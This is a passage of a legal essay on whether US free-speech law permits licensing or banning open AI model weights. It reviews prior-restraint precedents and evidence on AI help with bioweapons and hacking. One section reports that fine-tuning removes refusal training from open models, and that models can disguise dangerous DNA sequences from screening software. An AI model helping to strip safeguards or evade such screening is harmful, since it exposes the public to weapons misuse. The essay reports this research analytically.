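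A developer could answer that a 20-year sentence stops publication as surely as an injunction does. *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995) offers some support. The Court there demanded a stronger justification for a blanket ban on federal employees accepting fees for speeches and articles, partly because the ban deterred speech in advance. But every criminal law is meant to deter, and a court would probably follow *Alexander*. A flat ban might therefore avoid the presumption against prior restraints, even though a licensing rule that approved nine models out of ten would attract it. The flat ban would, however, be harder to justify under intermediate or strict scrutiny, because it would also burden the nine harmless models.

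### What a lawful licensing scheme needs

Courts allow some licensing of speech if the procedure is fair enough. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censorship board, although the state admitted that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction and set out three safeguards. The censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. The court must then decide promptly, and the censor must bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. In a later case about customs officials who seized obscene photographs, the Court gave the officials 14 days to begin proceedings and the judge 60 days to finish them.

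These safeguards do not apply to every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court let Chicago require permits for park events with more than 50 people without these safeguards, because the rule had nothing to do with what anyone would say there. Officials still needed clear standards, and applicants needed a way to challenge a refusal in court. Whether a licensing rule for models needs the safeguards would therefore depend on whether it is content-based or content-neutral. Requiring a licence for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would seem similar to the park rule. But if officials could refuse the licence because the model explains too much about pathogens, a judge might treat them more like Maryland's film censors.

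Mark and Scher call release licensing an "administrative prior restraint" and expect courts to permit it even if the First Amendment protects model development or outputs. They compare it to the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Those comparisons are useful if weights are not speech, but the encryption cases are closer if they are. Rozenshtein recounts that the trial judge in *Bernstein* held that the export licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The Ninth Circuit panel agreed in an opinion that was later withdrawn. It reasoned that officials had almost unlimited discretion, an application could wait indefinitely once it was referred to the president, and applicants generally could not appeal to a court.

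The United States briefly had a licensing rule for model weights. According to Lawfare, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put them on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it. The rule exempted published weights, so it would not have produced a test case on open release. According to the Harvard Law Review article on the Fable order, the general exemption for widely disseminated software reflects First Amendment values of free access to information. Congress would give up that protection if it required a licence for open weights.

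The government's recent dealings with AI companies would not meet even the lighter standard for park permits. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it used unpublished criteria and a closed process, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes a newer framework as a de facto licensing system. The administration still had not published that framework in mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

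A court might strike down such a framework even if it were called voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, and police visited the distributors to check what they had done in response. The Supreme Court treated this as a system of prior restraint. A developer that had withheld its weights because of official threats could cite the case, but it would first have to establish that releasing them was speech.

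### Two ways to build in safeguards

Uncertainty over whether weights are speech is a good reason to include the First Amendment safeguards that Vagle recommends. Without them, a licensing scheme could be struck down if courts decided that the First Amendment covers weights, perhaps years after companies and officials had begun to rely on the scheme.

Under *Freedman*, a weights licence would need a short deadline for the official's decision and published grounds for refusal. To refuse a licence, the government would have to sue promptly and prove its case. This procedure would be harder to operate for models than for films, because a judge can watch a film in an afternoon, while testing a model for dangerous capabilities may take experts weeks and involve classified information. The law would also have to provide for missed deadlines. Allowing release by default would protect the developer,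 but nobody could withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

Courts might relax the requirement that the government go to court itself. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for adult businesses, the lead opinion did not impose it on the city, because a business that needs a licence to operate has a strong incentive to sue. A company with an expensive model has the same incentive, but a small university laboratory might drop the project instead of suing.

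Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers would not need a general licence and could release any model unless a judge had suspended it at the Commerce Department's request. The News International reports that the draft bars all other departments and officials from suspending models. Companies could pay for assessments by evaluators on a Commerce Department register, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

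This is closer to *Freedman* than the House's FRONTIER Act is. The House bill's provisional orders could last 45 days, about three times as long as customs officials were given to begin proceedings over the photographs, and it would be up to the developer, not the government, to go to court afterwards. The written findings behind a final order would help if a court applied the more lenient rule from the Chicago case.

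Sending the decision to a judge does not remove the constitutional problem. The government also went to court in the Pentagon Papers case, and it lost. If weights are speech, the judge would still have to ask whether the danger was serious and certain enough. Anthropic's threshold and Stewart's standard both require immediacy, but Anthropic's requires a threat rather than the near-certainty Stewart demanded, and it also counts financial damage, which may not be irreparable. A developer could upload an open-weight model during the evaluator's 72 hours unless the law also made it wait, and a compulsory waiting period would itself be a restraint that the government had to justify.

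## What evidence would justify a ban

If publishing weights is at least partly speech, the government needs evidence to defend a ban. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will materially reduce them, according to the lead opinion in *Turner Broadcasting*. It must also show that milder measures would not work. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that kept most people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics, because the state had not shown that it needed to restrict so much speech.

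Strict scrutiny requires stronger proof. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to children by citing studies that found a correlation between such games and aggression. The Court said that ambiguous proof was not enough because the state bore the risk of uncertainty. A lawyer defending a weights ban would rather cite *Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Court accepted the government's predictions about terrorism without demanding proof of every step.

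In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks. Its report is now mainly of historical interest because the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, and most experiments on AI and biology published by then had asked people to write plans or find information, not do laboratory work. Researchers have since run a large laboratory trial, and government institutes have tested individual open models.

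### Help with biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that access to AI models had little effect on novices' performance in the laboratory. The trial randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted, without instruction, tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

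The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps. The researchers pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or increased it substantially.

Results from tests on a computer are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The two studies are compatible, since someone may answer a question about growing cells correctly and still contaminate the dish.

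Before releasing its open model Beam, the American company Reflection AI compared it with another open model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored nine of the Beam users' plans and eight of the Kimi users' plans at zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

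Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial doesn't support such a firm conclusion, because it had no group working without AI and a sample of 20 could easily miss a rare success. The score of 56 may have been a fluke, or the person who achieved it may be the kind of user legislators worry about.

Under intermediate scrutiny, a court could reasonably accept that biological misuse is a real concern, given the gains on computer-based tasks and the number of people an attack could kill. Under strict scrutiny, a challenger would compare the laboratory trial with the inconclusive studies in *Brown*. The government's best answer is that the trial used models from mid-2025, which the best open models have since overtaken. The age of the tested models makes the trial weak evidence that current models are safe, but is not evidence that they are dangerous.

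### Help with cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking is more direct because a model can carry out much of an attack itself. Four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British and American government institutes that test AI models released a joint assessment of its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models, all closed, reached step 28.5 on average.

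In a second test, models tried to exploit 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models were able to run their own code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it initial access. Their simulated network had no defenders, so the result may overstate what the model could do against a well-run company. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, found that the model was much more reliable than earlier open models but had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges.

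A court would more likely apply intermediate scrutiny to a ban aimed at hacking, and this evidence would probably satisfy the first part of that test, since the government could show a judge a model completing an attack. If the court applied strict scrutiny instead, the government would have a compelling interest in protecting hospitals and power stations. But it would need evidence that open models threaten networks like theirs, which the tests on Kimi K3 do not provide.

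### How easily people can remove safeguards

Developers often point to the training that teaches their models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's researchers tried to undo that training in the open-weight model gpt-oss before the company released it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, imitating an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

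Removing only a model's refusals takes far fewer resources. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, people have stripped the safeguards from large open models within days of release. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, 23 of them open, with requests for help with terrorism. Two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

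The best-supported part of the government's case is that users can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are released. Under either test, a developer would struggle to argue that refusal training is an adequate alternative to a ban. But removing safeguards only exposes abilities the model already has. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI had not judged o3 highly dangerous.

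The terrorism tests also help challengers. About a third of all responses gave real assistance, and the article found no clear division between open and closed models. A challenger could ask why Congress would ban open models and leave closed ones on sale. The government would reply that only the operator of a closed model can still step in after a failure.

### What a new release adds

A judge also needs to know the marginal risk, meaning the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. OpenAI relied on this comparison when it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They gave extra training only to gpt-oss, so they probably overstated its advantage over the other models.

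The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how much a release might add. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A 2024 Epoch AI estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, but that figure is out of date.

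General ability is a poor guide to danger, however. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out, yet did far worse than the leading closed models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, measured hacking separately and found that two leading open models from before Kimi K3 trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in most of 2025.

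Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any open model before it. GLM-5.2, the previous best, reached only step 11 of the simulated attack on average. A government lawyer could therefore have argued in July 2026 that releasing Kimi K3 would make a new level of hacking ability available without supervision. A lawyer trying to stop Beam on biological grounds would have had a much weaker argument, because stronger open models were already available.

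Defenders of a ban object that courts could underestimate the danger if they assess marginal risk one release at a time. Ten models might each be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but the tenth could be much more dangerous than anything available before the first. The FRONTIER Act's exception for public information avoids part of this problem by disregarding information that only similar AI models have made public. But the choice of baseline does not change what the ban would achieve. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, a court applying strict scrutiny would probably conclude that banning another one is unnecessary. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have more room to argue that each additional model makes misuse a little easier, though it would still need evidence of a material effect.

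### Whether a national ban would reduce the harm

An American ban would mainly restrict American developers, who do not make the best open models. It could have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro from Beijing. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week.

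A law is under-inclusive if it restricts some conduct but not other conduct that causes the same harm. A ban on publishing American weights would be under-inclusive if Americans could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Courts regard such gaps as a sign that a law will not work or that the government has not given its real reason. In *Brown*, the Court noted that California's own expert had found similar effects from cartoons, which the state did not restrict. But courts sometimes uphold under-inclusive laws. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, although their committees could still ask. It said that a state need not address every part of a problem at once, even under strict scrutiny.

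Congress could close the gap by banning downloads as well, but that ban would be hard to enforce. Moonshot put Kimi K3's weights on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the licence lets people modify and redistribute the model, with conditions for some large commercial users. Congress could order an American website to delete its copy but could not reach private copies or those on foreign servers.

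The government has a better argument when a model is very large. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs far more hardware than most people own, so most users depend on a company to run it for them. Even Moonshot ran short of computers. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after announcing Kimi K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A law against hosting dangerous models could therefore keep casual users away from them, even if a foreign intelligence service had its own copy. A court applying intermediate scrutiny might count that as a material benefit. A judge applying strict scrutiny, however, would expect the government to consider a law aimed at hosting companies as a narrower alternative to banning the release of weights.

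Cooperation between countries would make a ban more effective. In autumn 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, according to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If the Chinese rules covered open weights, an American ban would leave fewer substitutes. Other governments may not join in, however. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to follow any tighter American restrictions on Chinese AI.

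Nobody can recall published weights, and both sides can use this fact. The government can argue that if it waits for an attack, it loses its only chance to prevent one, so a court should accept well-founded predictions. A challenger can argue that once the weights are out, a ban on that model achieves very little. Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different times. The government's case is strongest just before someone releases a model with a dangerous ability that no open model yet has. It weakens as soon as an equivalent appears abroad. Since open models trail closed ones by months and constitutional cases can take years, a ban based on a fixed level of ability could lose its factual basis before the case ends.

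### Testing, filtering and other alternatives

The most obvious alternative to a flat ban is to test models and block the release of only the dangerous ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends that such tests cover ways a malicious user could modify the model, as the company's own tests did. Government testers can work quickly. AISI and CAISI published results on Kimi K3 a week after its announcement, although they ran only a limited set of tests.

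A law is over-inclusive if it restricts speech that does not cause the harm. A testing rule would be less over-inclusive than a flat ban, but a badly chosen test can still have this fault. Suppose Congress banned every model that beat expert biologists on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, an exam about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. Reflection AI gave the exam to 13 open models, and all of them scored well above the experts' reference score. The ban would cover the model Beam, although nine of its ten users scored zero when they tried to write a usable plan.

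The fact that models can be tested for dangerous abilities would seriously weaken the case for a flat ban under intermediate scrutiny and might well defeat it under strict scrutiny. The government's main reply is that tests can miss such abilities. AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not try to get the best performance out of them. That supports requiring a margin of safety, but it hardly justifies banning models that test far below the limit.

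Staged release would give defenders time. Özcan and colleagues propose making a model more widely available only as evidence of its safety accumulates. A developer might first offer the model as a hosted service, then give the weights to selected researchers, and finally publish them. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can prepare. A compulsory delay of a few months would burden speech less than a permanent ban, so it would be easier to defend under intermediate scrutiny. The delay would still be a prior restraint if weights are speech, and the government would have to explain what defenders would do with the time.

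Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training, which leaves less for anyone to unlock. Moonshot did this with hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, but it still outperformed the previous Kimi model. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data used to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biological ability.

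Researchers have tried to make such gaps in a model's knowledge hard to repair. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they used a strict filter to remove more than 8% of the documents before training models with 6.9 billion weights. They combined this with further training designed to resist tampering, and describe one resulting model as state of the art in tamper resistance. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as these models. *Guardrails Under Test* says no open-weight developer has publicly demonstrated a convincing solution. A model can also use information it never learned if a user supplies it in a document.

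Filtering and tamper-resistant training are therefore not yet proven substitutes for a ban on the most dangerous models. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government could reject them if it showed that they would protect the public much less than a ban would. Under strict scrutiny, it would need evidence that they would fail against the particular danger it cited, but Moonshot's result suggests that filtering can at least reduce hacking ability. A law requiring developers to filter their data would raise its own First Amendment question, because officials would decide which information a model could learn.

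Liability would leave developers free to publish but make them pay for foreseeable harm. It would encourage careful testing, but a released model could not be recalled by suing its developer, and victims might be unable to prove that an attack would have failed without the model. A small developer could not pay for a catastrophe, and a foreign one might ignore the judgment. A court applying intermediate scrutiny could reasonably find liability inadequate by itself. Under strict scrutiny, the government would also have to explain why liability combined with compulsory testing would not be enough.

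For biological weapons, a challenger would also propose requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. Such a law would restrict a physical product rather than publication, which makes it an attractive alternative under both tests. But better models may make screening less effective. Reflection AI tested whether models could disguise ten dangerous sequences from screening software while still allowing someone to reconstruct them. Kimi K3 scored 46.2% and Beam 27.9%. A panel of AI models did the scoring and nobody ordered any DNA, so the results do not show that real companies would have filled the orders. They do give the government some evidence that screening might not be enough, but they are irrelevant to a ban aimed at hacking.

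### The cost to research, defence and competition

A ban would stop some lawful work that cannot be done with hosted models. AISI's Model Transparency team does safety research that requires access to weights. Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models and used three open models to grade some of the answers. A broad ban would have made it harder to collect the evidence a court needs to decide whether a ban is justified.

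Defenders use open models too, as Hugging Face did after its July 2026 break-in. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect and repair old, neglected software. The same abilities help attackers find weaknesses in that software, and researchers have not established which side benefits more overall.

Open models also put pressure on prices. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was less capable on that test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day. That was twice the volume OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. Estimates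 of the wider economic benefit are less direct. Özcan and colleagues cite a projection that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they found little research on open-weight AI.

These harms do not all count equally in court. The First Amendment tests weigh the burden on speech, so a researcher who cannot publish a modified model has a much better argument than a company that must pay more for a chatbot. Under intermediate scrutiny, Congress could make a ban easier to defend by letting qualified researchers and defenders obtain the weights under secure conditions. Under strict scrutiny, the government would also have to justify excluding everyone else, such as independent researchers without university posts. It would need evidence that giving these people access would create a serious risk, which the existing studies of novices do not measure.

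## Whether careful lawmaking protects a ban in United States courts

Even if Congress held two years of hearings on open weights, paid for laboratory studies and wrote detailed findings into a statute banning the most dangerous releases, the government would still have to prove in a First Amendment case that the ban was necessary. This work could help it do so.

American speech cases solidly support the claim that a good legislative process supplies evidence for a law, but not the claims that it lowers the level of scrutiny or that a bad process is enough to void a law. Courts choose the level of scrutiny by looking at what a law restricts and why, and they do not strike down a federal statute merely because Congress passed it in a hurry.

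### The cable television cases

The main authority for deferring to Congress is a pair of decisions about cable television. In 1992, after three years of hearings, Congress required cable operators to carry local broadcast stations, and larger systems had to reserve up to a third of their channels for these stations. The operators competed with the stations for advertising, and legislators feared that they would otherwise drop the stations and that the 40% of households without cable would lose free television.

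This record did not satisfy the Supreme Court at first. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the rules did not depend on what anyone broadcast. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing the lead opinion for four justices, said that courts owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions and that Congress need not compile the sort of record an agency would. But judges had to check that Congress had "drawn reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence".

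A government survey had found that about 20% of cable systems had dropped or refused a local station. Nobody had shown that any station had gone bankrupt or lost serious revenue as a result. The government also lacked evidence about how much cable programming the rules would displace and whether milder measures would work. Justice John Paul Stevens thought Congress had done enough, but he voted to send the case back because otherwise no outcome would have had a majority.

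The parties spent another 18 months gathering evidence and produced tens of thousands of pages. The Court then upheld the rules by five votes to four in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997). The new material included an internal memo in which a cable company ordered its systems to launch Starz, an affiliated film channel, and to clear a channel for it if none was free. There was also evidence that 94.5% of cable systems had not dropped any programming to comply with the rules.

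Some evidence favoured the cable companies. For example, the number of broadcast stations had kept growing while no such rules were in force. The majority said it had to decide only whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable and supported by substantial evidence, not whether it was right.

Kennedy gave two reasons for this deference. Congress can collect and assess far more information than a court, which matters especially when an industry is complex and changing fast. Congress also has the constitutional authority to make national policy, and policy requires predictions. The Court therefore defers more to Congress than to an administrative agency.

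AI is at least as complicated and fast-moving as cable television was in 1992, so a ban based on a compute threshold would be a natural candidate for this deference. If studies disagreed about whether open models help would-be attackers, Congress could rely on the more worrying ones, as long as that was reasonable. But the cable rules displaced little speech, whereas a ban stops a release altogether. Congress would be wise to find out which research projects depend on open weights, because the Supreme Court sent the cable case back in 1994 partly because it lacked evidence about the burden on speakers.

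The government would get less help from *Turner* in defending an order under the FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary of Commerce, not Congress, would predict how dangerous a particular model was.

### The TikTok decision

The arguments made in July 2026 for restricting Chinese open models were nearly identical to those once made against TikTok, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), an article critical of both campaigns. The government won the TikTok case, so officials defending a weights ban would study it closely.

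The statute, enacted in April 2024, barred American companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of it. The app had 170 million American users, some of whom sued along with the company. The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law anyway. The Supreme Court heard argument on 10 January 2025 and ruled for the government a week later, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

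The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, because it had no clear framework for laws that burden speech so indirectly. The statute directly regulated the company only by requiring a change of control, and it did not regulate the users at all. A court could likewise uphold a weights ban under intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether weights are speech. The next developer to challenge a ban would then have to argue from the beginning that the First Amendment covers weights.

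The Court chose intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to keep Americans' personal data from the Chinese government, a goal that didn't depend on what people said in their videos. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to demand the data, since it had better ways to get it. The Court did not require proof that China had ever used TikTok to collect data. Following *Turner*, it asked whether the government had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. It pointed to Chinese law, which required ByteDance to cooperate with intelligence work, and to China's years of collecting data about Americans. The Court also cited *Humanitarian Law Project*, the terrorism case, as a reason to respect the government's judgement on national security.

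The challengers suggested several milder measures, such as disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing. The Court answered that intermediate scrutiny gives the government some latitude, so it need not choose the mildest measure that would work. Officials had spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with ByteDance before concluding that it would not protect the country adequately.

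The legislative record also helped show Congress's motive. The government's second reason for the law was that China might secretly manipulate what TikTok users saw. That sounds much more like a concern about content, and TikTok argued that it should trigger strict scrutiny. The Court left that question open because it thought Congress would have passed the law even if its only reason had been to protect data. It noted that the House committee's report was overwhelmingly about data and that no legislator seemed to have disputed the risk. It also cited the votes of 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

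A good record can therefore help keep a case out of strict scrutiny, but only by showing that Congress had a content-neutral purpose. The House had passed the bill eight days after its introduction, and the Senate voted on it as part of a package that included military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, so the Court was not rewarding Congress for taking its time. Much of the evidence came from years of work by the executive branch.

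Two justices wrote separately. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that the First Amendment applied, because choosing and arranging videos is expressive and the law plainly burdened it. Justice Neil Gorsuch seriously doubted that the law was content-neutral and suspected that a stricter test should apply. He rejected the worry about covert manipulation as a justification, observing that others might call the same conduct "editorial discretion". But the record persuaded him that the government had a compelling interest in protecting data and that the several alternatives he considered would fail. Warnings to TikTok's users, for instance, would not protect the people listed in their phone contacts.

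*TikTok* would help the government less in defending a flat weights ban. The Court said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry, and it described the TikTok law as a conditional ban that a sale would lift. A developer under a flat ban would have no comparable way to keep releasing weights.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that published test results would make restrictions on Chinese models more likely to survive a legal challenge. The article reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request from American government testers for help with hacking and online scams. That would be useful evidence of a security risk. But the article also proposes testing models for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary and criticizes Chinese models for denying the Tiananmen Square massacre. If such criticism filled the hearings on a ban, a challenger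 could cite it to argue that Congress would not have acted on the security evidence alone.

### When Congress has little or no evidence

In 1988 Congress banned indecent commercial telephone messages for everyone, including adults, to stop children from calling "dial-a-porn" services. The Federal Communications Commission had spent years developing milder rules and had recently settled on credit card payments, access codes and scrambled messages. In *Sable Communications of California v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court let Congress ban obscene messages, which the First Amendment does not protect, but unanimously held that Congress could not ban messages that were only indecent.

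The government had asked the Court to defer to Congress's judgement that nothing short of a total ban would work. The Court replied that the record contained no findings to support that judgement. Some members of Congress had asserted that children would get around the Commission's rules, but none had offered a considered estimate of how many. The bill had gone straight to the floor without a committee report. At a hearing on a similar bill a year earlier, witnesses had said the rules would be effective and the government should try them.

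Congress could make the same mistake with open weights by setting up a testing programme and then banning all large releases before the programme produced results. A challenger could then cite *Sable* and argue that nobody knew whether testing would have been enough.

*Reno v. ACLU* (1997) concerned a federal law that made it a crime to send or display indecent material to children online. Congress held no hearing on the provisions until after the Senate had adopted them, when a Senate committee held a one-day hearing. The Supreme Court struck the provisions down, less than three months after it had deferred to Congress in the second cable case. The lack of hearings and findings was part of the reason the government could not show that it needed to restrict so much speech, but the Court did not hold that their absence made the law invalid.

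Congress tried to legislate more carefully in the Child Online Protection Act of 1998. The statute included a finding that its approach was the most effective and least restrictive way to protect children. It also created an expert commission, which later concluded that filtering software was more effective than the age checks the law encouraged. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court cited that conclusion in ruling against the government, and the law never took effect. A weights ban with a finding that "no less restrictive means exists" could fail in the same way if a government testing institute had published evidence to the contrary.

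In 1989 Congress revised the telephone law to require telephone companies, where they handled the billing, to block dial-a-porn unless a subscriber asked for it in writing. A Ninth Circuit panel upheld the revised law in an opinion by Judge Aldisert. Congress had replaced a total ban with a restriction that adults could lift, and that change probably helped the law survive more than any additions to the legislative record did.

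### Why judges check the facts for themselves

A legislature cannot settle a First Amendment case by declaring that some kind of speech is dangerous. In 1975 a newspaper in Norfolk, Virginia, accurately reported that a state commission was investigating a named judge. Revealing such investigations was a crime in Virginia, and a court fined the publisher $500. The state's highest court upheld the conviction, relying on the legislature's view of the danger. The Supreme Court reversed in *Landmark Communications, Inc. v. Virginia* (1978), saying that judges in a free-speech case must make their own inquiry whatever the legislature has found, because otherwise legislatures could decide how far free speech extends. The Court also noted that more than 40 states had similar commissions and operated them without criminal penalties for outsiders.

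Under *Landmark*, a statutory finding that releasing advanced weights creates "an imminent catastrophic risk" would not bind a judge. The government would have to produce the evidence for that finding.

In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Court found factual errors in a federal statute banning one method of abortion. Congress had found that no medical school taught the method and that doctors agreed it was never medically necessary, but trial evidence contradicted both findings. The Court said it had an independent duty to review facts when constitutional rights were at stake, but it upheld the ban by five votes to four because legislatures have wide discretion when medical opinion is divided. The Court has since abandoned the abortion right involved in the case, but not what it said about reviewing facts.

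In speech cases, uncertainty can count against the government. *Carhart* was not a speech case, so its passage on divided opinion may not help government lawyers who would like to apply it to experts' disagreement about the danger of open models. In *Brown*, the video game case, California argued that *Turner* allowed its legislature to choose between competing psychological studies. The Court replied that *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law, while California had a much heavier burden because its law was content-based. Justice Stephen Breyer would have deferred to the legislature on a technical question like this, and he attached a long list of studies to his dissent.

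*Brown* is the clearest authority against the idea that courts should apply less demanding scrutiny to a law because the legislature studied the problem. If a capability-based ban is content-based, a challenger would rely heavily on *Brown*. The government would cite *Humanitarian Law Project* in response, where the Court deferred on national security even though the law restricted speech based on its content. The Court has not said how much deference Congress would get if it banned the publication of dangerous technical information by people with no connection to an enemy.

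Under intermediate scrutiny, a government may still lose if it has not tried anything milder. In *McCullen*, the abortion clinic case, Massachusetts said it had already tried its existing laws against obstruction and harassment, but it could not identify a single prosecution under them in at least 17 years. It also had not seriously considered methods that other places used. In *TikTok*, the Court distinguished *McCullen* by saying that the government had not ignored less restrictive approaches that had already worked elsewhere.

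Before banning the release of weights, Congress would need to examine how well existing measures work, such as screening DNA orders and prosecuting hackers. The government might argue that trying milder measures first is too risky when one failure could be catastrophic, but that argument is strong only for a model more dangerous than those already online.

A long record may also fail to support the law Congress wrote. Before renewing part of the Voting Rights Act in 2006, Congress collected more than 15,000 pages of evidence on racial discrimination in elections. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court still struck down the formula that determined which states needed federal approval to change their voting rules, because it relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. That case was about federal power over the states, but a similar mismatch between evidence and law could arise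 much sooner with AI, since evidence about the models of 2026 might not justify the same compute threshold in 2028.

### Why a hasty law is still valid

A challenger would probably fail if the only complaint was that Congress had acted carelessly. One obstacle is the enrolled bill rule. Once the presiding officers of both houses have signed a bill and the president has approved it, courts accept that Congress passed that text. The rule comes from *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), in which importers challenged a tariff law because the text the president signed had omitted a section that both houses had passed. The Supreme Court refused to compare the law with the congressional journals. It wanted to respect the other branches, and it feared the uncertainty that would follow if anyone could undo a statute by finding a mistake in the journals.

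The enrolled bill rule can protect a law even when the House and Senate are known to have passed different texts. In 2006 the president signed a budget law with a 13-month limit on certain Medicare payments. The Senate had voted for 13 months, but because of a clerk's error, the House had voted for 36. The D.C. Circuit applied the rule in 2007 and rejected a challenge to the law.

The rule concerns only whether both houses passed the same text. A complaint about missing hearings is weaker still, because the Constitution does not require hearings, committee reports or findings, and it lets each house make its own rules. Congress could attach a weights ban to a defence bill late at night without violating the Constitution's requirements for passing a law. The challenger would have to argue that the ban lacked evidence, and the government might then supply that evidence in court, as it did in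 the cable case after 1994. A failure like the one in *McCullen* would be harder to repair, because lawyers cannot go back and try the milder measures.

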